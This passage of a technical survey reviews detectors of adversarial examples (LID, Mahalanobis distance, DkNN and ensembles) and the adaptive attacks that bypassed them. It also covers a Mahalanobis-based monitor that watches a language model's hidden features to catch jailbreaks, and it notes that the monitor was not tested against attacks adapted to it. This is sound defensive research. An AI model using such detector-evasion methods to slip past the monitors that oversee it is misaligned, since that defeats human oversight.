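### Combining Mahalanobis, LID and one-class scores

In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) tested the Mahalanobis detector, LID and a new detector on the same 24 combinations of network, image set and attack as Lee and colleagues. The new detector uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the features of clean images and scores each input by its position relative to that boundary. Their ensemble, ENAD, feeds the layer scores from all three detectors into one logistic regression.

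Among the single detectors, the one-class score had the best AUROC in 12 of the 24 combinations, Mahalanobis in 11 and LID in one. Mahalanobis beat LID in 23 combinations, and it had also beaten LID in Lee and colleagues' tests. The ensemble matched or beat every single detector in 22. It helped most against the attacks that were hardest to detect. For example, for DeepFool on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the best single detector had an AUROC of 85.22% and the ensemble 89.36%.

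The ensemble works because the detectors make different mistakes. When Craighero and colleagues compared them in pairs, each flagged a substantial number of adversarial examples that the other missed. The most useful layer also varied with the attack. On the DenseNets, it was a middle layer for FGSM and the last one for BIM, while for DeepFool and CW it depended on the image set. A regression that learns its layer weights from one attack may therefore weight the wrong layers heavily for another.

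### Training on the attack used in the test

Craighero and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with detectors fitted only to FGSM. Each cell of the table gives two AUROCs in per cent, first for a detector fitted to the attack in that row and then for one fitted to FGSM.

| Network, image set and attack | LID | Mahalanobis | One-class | ENAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10, BIM | 99.73 / 92.97 | 99.75 / 99.24 | 99.69 / 99.59 | 99.96 / 99.62 |
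| DenseNet, CIFAR-10, CW | 80.88 / 70.26 | 87.42 / 87.23 | 90.24 / 88.00 | 91.50 / 88.40 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100, BIM | 98.11 / 31.45 | 99.10 / 98.11 | 99.30 / 95.84 | 99.47 / 60.27 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100, CW | 72.80 / 72.57 | 86.86 / 82.06 | 88.95 / 84.57 | 92.15 / 84.71 |
| DenseNet, SVHN, BIM | 94.79 / 91.40 | 99.26 / 98.21 | 99.17 / 99.14 | 99.57 / 97.54 |
| DenseNet, SVHN, CW | 94.61 / 84.63 | 97.16 / 94.33 | 98.50 / 97.50 | 99.16 / 92.16 |
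| ResNet, CIFAR-10, BIM | 96.50 / 93.34 | 99.58 / 98.03 | 99.44 / 99.42 | 99.78 / 99.47 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, CW | 82.29 / 78.05 | 95.90 / 84.75 | 95.68 / 94.69 | 96.46 / 94.55 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, BIM | 96.76 / 46.06 | 96.92 / 95.69 | 95.79 / 94.18 | 99.26 / 96.68 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, CW | 78.51 / 76.24 | 91.68 / 88.70 | 91.24 / 87.56 | 94.08 / 91.51 |
| ResNet, SVHN, BIM | 90.78 / 85.03 | 97.16 / 95.15 | 98.12 / 96.90 | 98.59 / 93.38 |
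| ResNet, SVHN, CW | 88.16 / 76.43 | 92.13 / 86.85 | 93.29 / 89.70 | 94.62 / 81.72 |

With DeepFool included, there were 18 such tests on unfamiliar attacks. The ensemble performed best in only seven, the one-class detector in nine and Mahalanobis in two.

The ensemble's worst result was against BIM on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, where its AUROC fell to 60.27%, although Mahalanobis alone reached 98.11%. LID alone had an AUROC of 31.45%, so it usually rated adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones. The regression had probably given LID enough weight to cancel out the good scores. Craighero and colleagues still describe the ensemble as robust against unknown attacks. Lee and colleagues reported 68.62% for LID in the same setting, so two runs of nominally the same experiment differed by 37 points.

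A detector can fail on the attack it was trained on if the attacker computes the perturbation on a different network. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 classifier, with the same design plus one dropout layer, and used it to make adversarial examples for the original classifier. They report the same false alarm rates as before, so they evidently kept the detectors fitted to the original attacks. For PGD with a budget of 8 brightness levels, LID's detection rate fell from 94.39% to 2.78%. Its false alarm rate was 1.81%, so it flagged adversarial images hardly more often than clean ones.

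LID's detection rate for DeepFool rose from 63.57% to 88.39%, but its average over all the CIFAR-10 attacks fell from 67.1% to 30.4%. SFAD, which learns only from clean images, improved from 51.7% to 65.5%. These attackers knew nothing about the detector and worked from a copy of the classifier, as any attacker without access to the original would have to.

### Omitted inputs, small images and large perturbations

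Many tests, including Ma and colleagues' LID experiments, also leave out inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. This makes little difference on MNIST, where classifiers are nearly always right. It matters much more in Chen and Wu (2022), *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, which applies the detectors to recordings of brain activity. On one of the two datasets, the classifiers were right only about 45% of the time. For attacks computed directly on the target network, Chen and Wu kept only signals that the network classified correctly and that were then attacked successfully. This excluded more than half of that dataset's clean signals from the detector tests.

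A deployed detector would have to score those signals too. They may well look unusual, since the network misclassified them. Suppose a detector raises false alarms on 5% of correctly classified signals and 20% of misclassified ones. If 45% of signals are correctly classified, the overall false alarm rate is about 13%, but a test that drops the misclassified ones would give a rate of 5%.

Detection also seems easier when the images are small and there are few classes. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' tests, LID's average detection rate fell from 76.1% on MNIST to 45.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, while its false alarm rate rose. For ImageNet, they cite another group's test in which LID detected about 82% of attacks with a false alarm rate of about 14.5%. Yet LID detected 97.54% of PGD examples on Tiny-ImageNet when the budget was 16 brightness levels, almost as many as on CIFAR-10. The lower average there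 came mainly from attacks that made smaller changes.

Aldahdooh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for FGSM show how much the budget matters:

| Largest change per pixel (of 255) | Classifier's accuracy under attack | LID detection rate | LID false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.45% | 53.0% | 3.84% |
| 32 | 11.25% | 94.2% | 0.11% |

Quadrupling the budget made the classifier err only slightly more often, but it let the detector catch nearly all the adversarial images. An attacker therefore has little reason to use the larger budget, and a researcher who tests with it will report much better detection.

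A PGD attack with a small $L_2$ budget of 0.25 was harder to detect. It reduced the classifier's accuracy from 89.11% to 13.97%. LID detected 30.53% of the adversarial images and raised false alarms on 16.78% of the clean ones.

AutoAttack, the standard attack suite, has the same problem. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues, 2022) argues that its standard perturbations, which change each CIFAR-10 pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, are so conspicuous that simple detectors find almost all of them. The 94.39% that Aldahdooh and colleagues report for LID against PGD with the same limit fits that argument. A high detection rate against AutoAttack may therefore result more from the size of the perturbations than from the quality of the detector.

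### How many alarms are real?

Most tests use about as many adversarial inputs as clean ones, but in use adversarial inputs would probably be rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are adversarial, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. Then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

If a detector flags 95% of adversarial inputs ($d$) and 5% of clean inputs ($f$), and one input in 1,000 is adversarial, only about 1.9% of its alarms are real. On a test set that is half adversarial, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

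The next table applies the formula to Aldahdooh and colleagues' results, again assuming that one input in 1,000 is adversarial. The last two rows use averages over all the attacks with full access to the classifier.

| Detector and test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID, CIFAR-10, PGD with a budget of 8 levels | 94.39% | 1.81% | 5.0% |
| LID, CIFAR-10, CW limiting the largest change | 64.52% | 20.58% | 0.3% |
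| NIC, CIFAR-10, average | 78.65% | 10.08% | 0.8% |
| MagNet, MNIST, average | 78.69% | 0.20% | 28.3% |

At this rate of attack, a low false alarm rate matters more than a high detection rate. For half the alarms to be real, a detector that catches 95% of attacks could flag only about one clean input in 1,050. To measure a rate that low, a researcher would need more than 10,000 clean inputs to expect even ten false alarms, and some of the published tests use a few hundred images.

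Whether a 1.9% false alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A system that asks the user for a second photograph can tolerate many false alarms, but a hospital that sends every flagged scan to a specialist may not be able to. A persistent attacker can also get past a detector that catches 95% of attacks. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeds is about 51%.

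### Medical images and brain signals

Detection looked especially promising in medical imaging. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2021) tested simple detectors that use hidden-layer features, including LID, and reported AUROCs above 98% against standard attacks on the classifier. Another group later evaded such detectors by making the features of attacked scans resemble those of clean ones.

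Chen and Wu's results for brain signals were much more mixed. They tested LID, Mahalanobis distance and dropout uncertainty on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. One dataset has two classes, for whether the person had just received good or bad feedback. The other has four, for imagined movements of the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. Each test used recordings from a person whose data was not used to train the classifier, and the detectors used only the last layer.

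When the attacker had full access to the network, AUROCs ranged from 55.53% to 96.92% for LID and from 63.73% to 96.88% for Mahalanobis, depending on the network, dataset and attack. LID scored higher in 10 of the 12 tests with FGSM and PGD, and Mahalanobis scored higher in 5 of the 6 tests with CW.

When the attacker used FGSM on a substitute network instead, LID had the highest AUROC in all 18 tests, ranging from 57.26% to 86.59%. Mahalanobis reached 80.72% in one test and stayed between 48% and 56% in the others. This reverses the usual ranking on images. Chen and Wu suggest that Mahalanobis does worse because its means and covariance come from other people's recordings, whereas LID is computed by comparing the input with a batch of examples.

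Two details complicate that explanation. The substitute-network tests counted every attacked signal as adversarial, even if the network still classified it correctly. In one case, the attack lowered accuracy only from 65.85% to 58.14%, so most of the "adversarial" signals that the detector missed were probably harmless. Chen and Wu also used batches of 100 and searched for the best number of neighbours between 50 and 90, so LID described most of the batch and was no longer very local.

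The tests included no adaptive attack. In the transfer tests, LID and Mahalanobis detectors fitted to FGSM mostly kept their performance against PGD, and their AUROCs against CW ranged from about 65% to 91%. The AUROC of dropout uncertainty fell as low as 22.51% against CW.

### Speech models

In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) apply LID to WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. These networks learn from unlabelled recordings, and their features can then be used for speech recognition. A recording yields a feature vector for each short stretch of sound, so the researchers estimate LID for every stretch and take the harmonic mean of the estimates within each of the 12 layers. A small classifier then uses the 12 means to distinguish attacked recordings from those with ordinary noise.

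The comparison with noise is a strength of this test. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues matched PGD perturbations in loudness to random noise, background babble and a second speaker. At high noise levels, every kind of disturbance raised LID. At low levels, LID for recordings with ordinary noise fell back towards its values for clean recordings, but for attacked recordings it stayed high in the early layers. The AUROC for telling attacks from ordinary noise ranged from 78% to 100%.

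Neither of the two PGD attacks takes LID into account. One pushes the final features as far as possible from their original values, which may make it unusually visible to a feature-based detector. The other is designed to disrupt the transcript.

When Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues measured the rise in LID, they compared attacked speech with other attacked speech, and noisy speech with other noisy speech. They also chose the number of neighbours to give a large and stable difference from clean speech. Ma and colleagues' LID detector instead compares each input with clean examples, so the two sets of scores don't quite measure the same thing.

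### Models that connect images and text

Image-text models such as CLIP place pictures and captions in a shared feature space, where a picture lies close to a suitable description. They need no fixed list of classes, and an attack may change the picture, the text or both. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses any of four scores to detect altered pictures: LID, average distance to the nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis distance and kernel density. The LID detector applies logistic regression to scores from several layers, while the others apply a threshold to a score computed from the image encoder's output. Without class labels, Mahalanobis distance is measured from the mean of all clean features, as in the class-free score that Kamoi and Kobayashi tested.

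Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that features spread less evenly over the available directions in image-text models than in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. An attack can push features into directions that clean data hardly use. They show that, under assumptions about the covariance and the effect of the attack, this increases the expected distance from an altered picture to a randomly chosen clean one. Their reasoning also resembles Kamoi and Kobayashi's findings.

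They report consistently high AUROCs for classification and for matching pictures to text. Unlike the EEG and speech studies, theirs also tests adaptive attacks, which they say GeoDetect detects reliably. The theorem about expected distance does not guarantee this by itself, because it is about an average and an attacker can look for exceptions.

### Generated text and jailbreak prompts

Mahalanobis distance is also used for tasks other than detecting adversarial examples. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, use it to detect machine-written text, false statements by language models, hidden watermarks and adversarial examples. In each case, they estimate the mean and covariance from a pre-trained model's features for normal samples, such as human-written text.

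Zhang and colleagues mainly change how Lee and colleagues' method estimates the covariance. A few bad samples in the reference data can stretch an ordinary covariance matrix and make abnormal inputs look normal, so they search for a large subset of samples with the smallest spread and estimate the covariance from it. A second version discards individual feature values and keeps the rest of the sample. They also let each class have its own covariance. They report that the framework is effective on all four tasks, and their summary of the experiments mentions no adaptive attack. The new estimates protect against errors in the reference data, which are a different problem from deliberate changes to the input being tested.

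Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, use Mahalanobis distance to detect jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a language model give harmful answers it would normally refuse. A jailbreak need not be a small change to an ordinary prompt, so it is only loosely an adversarial example. TrajGuard fits one Gaussian to the hidden features of 8,000 benign instructions and another to those of 10,000 malicious ones. As the model writes its answer, TrajGuard computes

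$$r = d_{\text{benign}} - d_{\text{malicious}}$$

in eight selected layers, where each $d$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of one group. A rising $r$ means that the features are moving away from benign instructions and towards malicious ones. TrajGuard averages the score over layers and recent words, or parts of words, called tokens. If the average stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and the language model itself judges whether the text so far is harmful.

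Liu and colleagues monitored the model's answer because the features at the end of a jailbreak prompt often overlapped with those of benign prompts. The features drifted only once the model began to answer, and the delay varied between models. Llama-2-7B wrote more than 37 tokens on average before its score crossed the threshold, while Vicuna-7B crossed it almost at once.

Over four language models and 12 jailbreak methods, TrajGuard had an average defence rate of 95% and a false alarm rate below 1.5%. Both figures reflect the Mahalanobis score combined with the language model's judgement, which can cancel an alarm. If the defence rate is the share of attacks that fail, it also includes prompts that the model would have refused anyway. The false alarm rate is rather uncertain because the benign test set has 450 prompts, and 1.5% of these is fewer than seven. If one prompt in 1,000 were a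 jailbreak, and a detector caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged 1.5% of benign prompts, about 6% of its alarms would be for real jailbreaks.

The 12 jailbreak methods were already public and target language models in general, so none was designed to evade TrajGuard. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) conclude from tests of other jailbreak detectors that strong results against attacks that ignore a detector do not imply robustness to attacks that adapt to it.

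## How were the neighbour-based detectors bypassed?

LID and DkNN both depend on an input's list of nearest neighbours, which changes in jumps as the input moves. This is a problem for an attacker who knows about the detector, because most attacks follow a gradient. Later attacks either avoided the problem or replaced the choice of neighbours with a smooth approximation.

### Ma and colleagues' attack on their own detector

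Ma and colleagues added a term for the LID score to the CW attack:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x - x'\|_2^2 + \alpha\left(\ell(x') + \ell_{\mathrm{LID}}(x')\right)$$

$\ell(x')$ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label, and $\ell_{\mathrm{LID}}(x')$ is low when the image has a low LID in the layer just before softmax. The attack searches for the constant $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 1,000,000. Carlini and Wagner had successfully used the same approach against feature-density detection.

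Ma and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 test images from each dataset. When the detector used only the layer before softmax, the attack failed on 100% of images from MNIST, 95.7% from CIFAR-10 and 97.2% from SVHN. When the detector used every layer, the attack failed on every image. The second test was rather easy for the detector, because the attack still tried to lower the score in only one layer.

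"Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" concluded that including LID in the attacker's objective did not make detection harder. Elsewhere the paper is more cautious, stating that the main goal of LID is to characterise adversarial examples, not to serve as a pure defence. Its experiments used the attacks' default settings, and it left detection of attacks with different confidence levels to future work.

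### Why the gradient misleads the attacker

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that the failed attack is weak evidence of LID's robustness. The CW attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so it should always succeed eventually. For example, it could change the image into an ordinary photograph of another class, which would get a different label and usually pass the detector. Inputs that satisfy the attacker's objective therefore exist, but the search didn't find them.

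They traced the failure to the choice of neighbours. If the neighbours are fixed, the LID estimate is a smooth function of the input, and its gradient shows how to change the distances to those neighbours. But other examples may become the nearest ones as soon as the input moves.

Suppose again that $k = 4$ and that the neighbours lie at distances 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00, which gives an LID of about 22.6. An attacker can lower the estimate by moving the input away from the farthest neighbour. If that neighbour's distance grew to 1.10 and the other three stayed the same, the estimate would fall to about 8.6. But if a fifth example lay at distance 1.01, it would become the new fourth neighbour and the estimate would fall only to about 19.4, a much smaller improvement than the attacker would expect from the gradient.

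Athalye and colleagues found that images made with such gradients were either still classified correctly or still detected. Feature density avoids this difficulty because it sums a smooth function of the distances to many examples, and no example suddenly enters or leaves the sum. This may be why a similar attack worked against density.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven, including LID, had obfuscated gradients, meaning that they gave an attacker missing or misleading gradients. Its attacks bypassed six of the seven completely and one partially. One sign of obfuscated gradients is that an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time. Other signs are that a one-step attack works better than an iterative one, or that random search finds adversarial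 examples where gradient-based attacks do not.

### High-confidence adversarial examples

Athalye and colleagues did not need to solve the gradient problem for LID because they attacked only the classifier, not the LID score. They generated high-confidence adversarial examples, which lie well past the decision boundary. They tested these on two detectors, one from Ma and colleagues trained on CW examples and one they trained themselves on FGSM examples.

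The attack reduced classifier accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2% with a perturbation budget of 0.015 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, or about 4 of 255 brightness levels. LID detected 3% of the adversarial examples at a false alarm rate of 2% on unaltered test images, hardly better than flagging inputs at random.

The paper's summary table gives a different figure for LID, 5% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. A larger budget should not raise the classifier's accuracy, so the two figures may measure different things. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the 2% and the 3% would add up to 5% if, for example, the table counts detected examples as failed attacks.

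An attacker can bypass the detector without access to it by raising the attack's confidence setting, $\kappa$. This makes an image's features more like those of an ordinary member of the wrong class. Ma and colleagues had trained and tested the detector on low-confidence CW examples, with $\kappa = 0$.

BIM-b also goes far past the boundary, yet LID detected it very well. One difference is that the attack that evaded LID used much smaller perturbations. It changed each pixel by at most 0.015, which limits the $L_2$ norm to 0.83, whereas Ma and colleagues' BIM-b images from CIFAR-10 had an average $L_2$ perturbation of 3.39.

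### Training on high-confidence examples

An obvious fix is to train the detector on high-confidence examples. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tried this in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, using the networks that Ma and colleagues had released. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with CW and its variant EAD, varying the confidence setting $\kappa$ from 0 to 40.

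Each cell of the table gives two detection rates in per cent. Both are for detectors trained on the same attack they are tested on, the first with the same $\kappa$ and the second with all five values of $\kappa$ together. EAD has two rules for choosing its final image, and the table uses the one that combines the sum of the absolute pixel changes with the $L_2$ distance.

| $\kappa$ | MNIST, CW | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, CW | CIFAR-10, EAD |
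|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.56 / 44.75 | 60.38 / 44.35 | 89.17 / 44.58 | 42.92 / 42.92 |
| 10 | 53.83 / 44.75 | 53.52 / 44.75 | 65.35 / 43.05 | 60.38 / 43.05 |
| 20 | 36.79 / 31.14 | 36.49 / 31.95 | 43.18 / 42.67 | 46.87 / 43.31 |
| 30 | 31.45 / 31.85 | 35.28 / 31.55 | 43.31 / 43.69 | 44.33 / 44.58 |
| 40 | 48.89 / 39.21 | 45.56 / 36.89 | 40.38 / 41.65 | 41.27 / 43.05 |

LID detected 89.17% of low-confidence CW examples on CIFAR-10, but only about 40 to 43% once $\kappa$ reached 20, even though the detector had trained on exactly those examples. It detected EAD poorly on CIFAR-10 even at $\kappa = 0$. These rates are hard to interpret because Lu and colleagues don't give false alarm rates. The AUROC for CW on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.05% at $\kappa = 0$ to 82.87% at $\kappa = 40$, so the scores still carried some information about the attack.

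Training the detector on a mixture of confidence levels made detection worse. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate for low-confidence CW examples halved, while the rate for high-confidence ones barely changed. This surprised Lu and colleagues. The reason may be that low- and high-confidence examples change the layer scores differently, and a logistic regression has only one set of weights for both.

Aldahdooh and colleagues also found detection difficult near the boundary. They used HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the classifier's predicted labels and leaves the image close to the boundary. LID was effective against it only on CIFAR-10. They suggest that distances to neighbours are hard to estimate near the boundary, but this does not easily account for LID's success against low-confidence CW examples, which are also close to it.

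#### Examples made on another network

Lu and colleagues also attacked a different network with similar accuracy and gave the resulting images to the original one. The detector was again trained on examples made with the same attack and the same $\kappa$, but computed on the original network. The last column, calculated from their other figures, gives the share of images that fooled the classifier and passed the detector. All results are in per cent.

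| Image set, attack and $\kappa$ | Classifier's accuracy | Detection rate | Misclassified and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CW, 0 | 98.89 | 25.90 | 0.6 |
| MNIST, CW, 20 | 57.96 | 34.67 | 28.5 |
| MNIST, CW, 40 | 5.24 | 36.29 | 61.4 |
| MNIST, EAD, 40 | 1.81 | 31.25 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CW, 0 | 96.30 | 1.01 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, CW, 40 | 84.45 | 17.70 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, EAD, 40 | 69.29 | 23.43 | 19.4 |

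The MNIST results are stronger evidence against LID than the CIFAR-10 results. Detection rates on CIFAR-10 were very low, but the classifier still labelled most of those images correctly, so missing them did no harm. On MNIST at $\kappa = 40$, nearly every image fooled the classifier, and about two in three also evaded the detector.

### Copying another image's features to fool DkNN

DkNN should be harder to fool than LID with high-confidence examples, because it checks the neighbours' labels in every layer. Pushing an image far past the decision boundary changes its neighbours in the last layers but not necessarily in the first. Papernot and McDaniel therefore aimed their own adaptive attack at the first layer.

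The attack paired each image with a guide, the image from another class whose first-layer features were most similar to its own. It then used a method devised by Sabour and colleagues to alter the original image, bringing its first-layer features as close as possible to the guide's. Every later layer computes its features from the first layer's, so if the match is good enough, the altered image should have much the same neighbours as the guide throughout the network.

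The attack changed DkNN's predicted label for 19.6% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.3 and for 70.0% of SVHN images at a budget of 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel argue that the successful images were no longer proper adversarial examples, because a person would find them ambiguous or even see the new digit. They question whether a pixel norm is a good measure of what people notice.

This objection is fair for the images they made, but it doesn't show that every successful attack on DkNN must change what an image depicts, because their attack did more than it had to. DkNN adds up votes over all layers, so an attacker only needs enough neighbours from the wrong class in total and can leave the first layer mostly unchanged. The neighbours also don't have to be those of one particular guide.

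### A smooth version of the neighbour vote

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, attacked the vote directly. A training example has one vote if it lies within a distance $\eta$ of the input, where $\eta$ is the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, and no vote otherwise. A gradient is useless here, since a small move of the input usually changes no votes at all. They replaced the sudden step from one vote to none with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

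$$\min_{x'} \sum_{\lambda} \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, \sigma\left(\|f_\lambda(x_i) - f_\lambda(x')\|_2 - \eta_\lambda\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4u}}$$

Here $f_\lambda$ gives the features in layer $\lambda$, and the $x_i$ are training examples chosen as guides. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for a guide from the wrong class and −1 for one from the correct class. The sigmoid is steep near the threshold and almost flat elsewhere, so the attack concentrates on guides close to gaining or losing a vote.

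To save time, Sitawarin and Wagner kept the guides and thresholds fixed. As guides, they used the 75 examples of one wrong class that were nearest to the input in the first layer. They set each threshold $\eta_\lambda$ to the average distance between a training example and its $k$-th neighbour.

They compared their attack with Papernot and McDaniel's feature copying on MNIST. The means in the table are for successful adversarial examples, except in the first row.

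| Attack | Limit on the change | DkNN's accuracy | Mean $L_2$ norm | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.83% | – | 0.66 |
| Feature copying | 0.2 per pixel | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Smooth vote | 0.2 per pixel | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Feature copying | $L_2$ norm of about 3.5 | 50.04% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Smooth vote | $L_2$ norm of about 3.5 | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.38 |
| Smooth vote | Penalty on the $L_2$ norm | 0.00% | 2.16 | 0.05 |

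With the same budget of 0.2 per pixel, feature copying lowered the accuracy by about ten percentage points, while the smooth vote lowered it to 17.44%. With a budget of 0.3, the smooth vote lowered it to zero.

In one example, the attack made DkNN classify a six as a five. The image's nearest neighbours in the first layer were still mostly sixes, while almost all of those in the last layer were fives. DkNN is designed to detect this kind of disagreement between layers. The disagreement did lower the credibility, but the prediction was still wrong.

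Rejecting every input with credibility below 0.1 would stop 72% of the adversarial examples at a budget of 0.2 and 57% at 0.3. It would also lower accuracy on clean digits to 91.15%, which is poor for MNIST. The attack wasn't designed to raise credibility, so these detection rates are probably too favourable to DkNN.

How visible the changes were depended on the norm. When Sitawarin and Wagner limited the change per pixel, the attack usually spread the perturbation over the whole image, and the digit was still recognisable as the same one. When they limited the $L_2$ norm instead, the attack often altered the strokes themselves. Most of these changes were subtle, but some removed the line that distinguishes a six from a five, and a few adversarial fours had closed tops and could pass for nines. Papernot and McDaniel's objection therefore applies to some of these images but not to most.

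### Updating the neighbours during the attack

The 2019 attack still relied on guides and thresholds that became outdated as the image moved. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, made four main changes:

- The attack recomputes the guides and the thresholds every 10 to 100 steps or so. Doing this at every step would be ideal but takes too much computation.
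- Half of the guides come from the correct class, and the attack pushes the image away from these.
- Some searches start from nearby training images of other classes, which makes it less likely that the attack gets stuck.
- Instead of a sigmoid, the objective uses a function that is zero once a guide is on the desired side of the threshold.

For ordinary nearest-neighbour classification of pixels with $k = 1$, we can compare these attacks with the smallest change that alters the classification. Each training image has a cell around it, containing the points nearer to it than to any other training image. The walls of the cell are flat, so an exact method can find the smallest move into a cell of another class. In a test with handwritten threes and fives, these smallest moves had a mean $L_2$ norm of 2.48. The mean was 3.43 for the 2019 attack, 39% above the minimum, and 2.75 for the 2020 attack,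 11% above it.

The exact method took 30 hours, while the 2020 attack took about five minutes. The number of cells grows exponentially with $k$, and when a neural network computes the features, the cell walls are no longer flat in pixel space. The exact method therefore doesn't help with DkNN, and any published perturbation size for DkNN is only an upper limit on the smallest perturbation an attacker needs.

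The next table gives the mean $L_2$ norm each attack needed on MNIST. The last column is for an adversarially trained version of the same network.

| Model | 2019 attack | 2020 attack | 2020 attack, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 1.99 | 1.75 | 2.46 |
| Neighbours in the last hidden layer only | 2.10 | 1.52 | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues' method | 2.01 | 1.26 | 2.40 |

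The 2020 attack succeeded on all 100 test images for every model. Without any neighbour search, CW needed a mean perturbation norm of 1.40 to fool the ordinary network and 2.83 to fool the adversarially trained one. DkNN increased the perturbation the attacker needed by about 26%, whereas adversarial training alone doubled it.

Dubey and colleagues' method offered no benefit in this test, since fooling it took a smaller perturbation than fooling the undefended network. Sitawarin and Wagner caution that they tested it only on MNIST, whereas its designers built it for ImageNet and a very large collection of photographs.

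### Other ways to obtain a gradient

In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network to imitate the neighbour search. The network takes a layer's features and predicts what share of the nearest neighbours belongs to each class. Because the network is differentiable, the attacker can run FGSM or BIM through it and then use the resulting image against the real DkNN.

Imitating the shares as well as the winning label helps the attacker. A network that learned only the labels would closely resemble the original classifier, so the attacker could learn little about the neighbours from its gradients. Using a network trained with both parts of the objective, BIM lowered DkNN's accuracy to 5.97% on MNIST and 10.23% on SVHN, compared with 16.80% and 17.90% for ordinary BIM, which ignores the neighbours.

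These attacks worked much less well on networks that had undergone adversarial training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ASK*, report that neither the 2019 smooth vote nor AdvKNN did particularly well against DkNN on such a network for CIFAR-10. Their own attack drops the voting threshold and compares the classes by average distance. For each class $c$ it takes $K$ nearby training examples $x_{c,1}, \dots, x_{c,K}$ and computes

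$$S_c = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{K\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \|f(x') - f(x_{c,i})\|\right), \qquad L = -\log\frac{S_y}{\sum_c S_c}$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply similarity falls with distance. The attack changes the image to increase $L$, which moves its features away from examples of the correct class and towards examples of any other. It can add up the losses from several layers, as DkNN adds up votes.

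On CIFAR-10 and on a small subset of ImageNet, this attack lowered accuracy by at least 13 percentage points more than the two earlier attacks did. In one example, it changed the class of four of a truck image's five nearest neighbours, while the earlier attacks failed with the same budget. Wang and colleagues also designed it for attackers who don't know which layers DkNN uses or how many neighbours it counts, so keeping these details secret may offer little protection.

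### How visible is an attack with high credibility?

If the system also rejects inputs with low credibility, an attack must change DkNN's label and keep the credibility high enough to avoid rejection. The table lists the mean perturbation and the credibility that different attacks achieved on MNIST.

| Attack | Mean $L_2$ norm | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020, smallest change | 1.75 | Very low |
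| Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019, penalty on the $L_2$ norm | 2.16 | 0.05 on average |
| Li and colleagues | 3.01 | 0.46 on average |
| Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019, $L_2$ norm of about 3.5 | 3.38 | 0.38 on average |
| Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020, about 98% of neighbours from the wrong class | 3.39 | At least 0.275 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020, all neighbours from the wrong class | 4.03 | 1 |

Turning three black pixels white gives an $L_2$ norm of about 1.7, and turning 16 white gives 4. An attacker who wanted high credibility thus had to change the image roughly twice as much as one who only wanted the wrong label. Sitawarin and Wagner describe the changes with a norm of 3.39 or more as clearly visible, with recognisable parts of the target digit. They conclude that credibility may be a good way to filter out such attacks on MNIST, but add that a better attack could prove them wrong.

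Li and colleagues' result already suggests this, since their attack reached a higher average credibility than the 2019 attack with a smaller perturbation. But an average can hide many examples with low credibility. A credibility threshold of 0.5 would have caught 71.42% of one set of their adversarial examples, but it would also have rejected 47.54% of clean digits, which makes it impractical.

The trade-off is probably worse on harder images. In Papernot and McDaniel's results, more clean images have low credibility for house numbers and traffic signs than for MNIST, so the same threshold would cause more false alarms.

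## How do attacks match the feature statistics of clean data?

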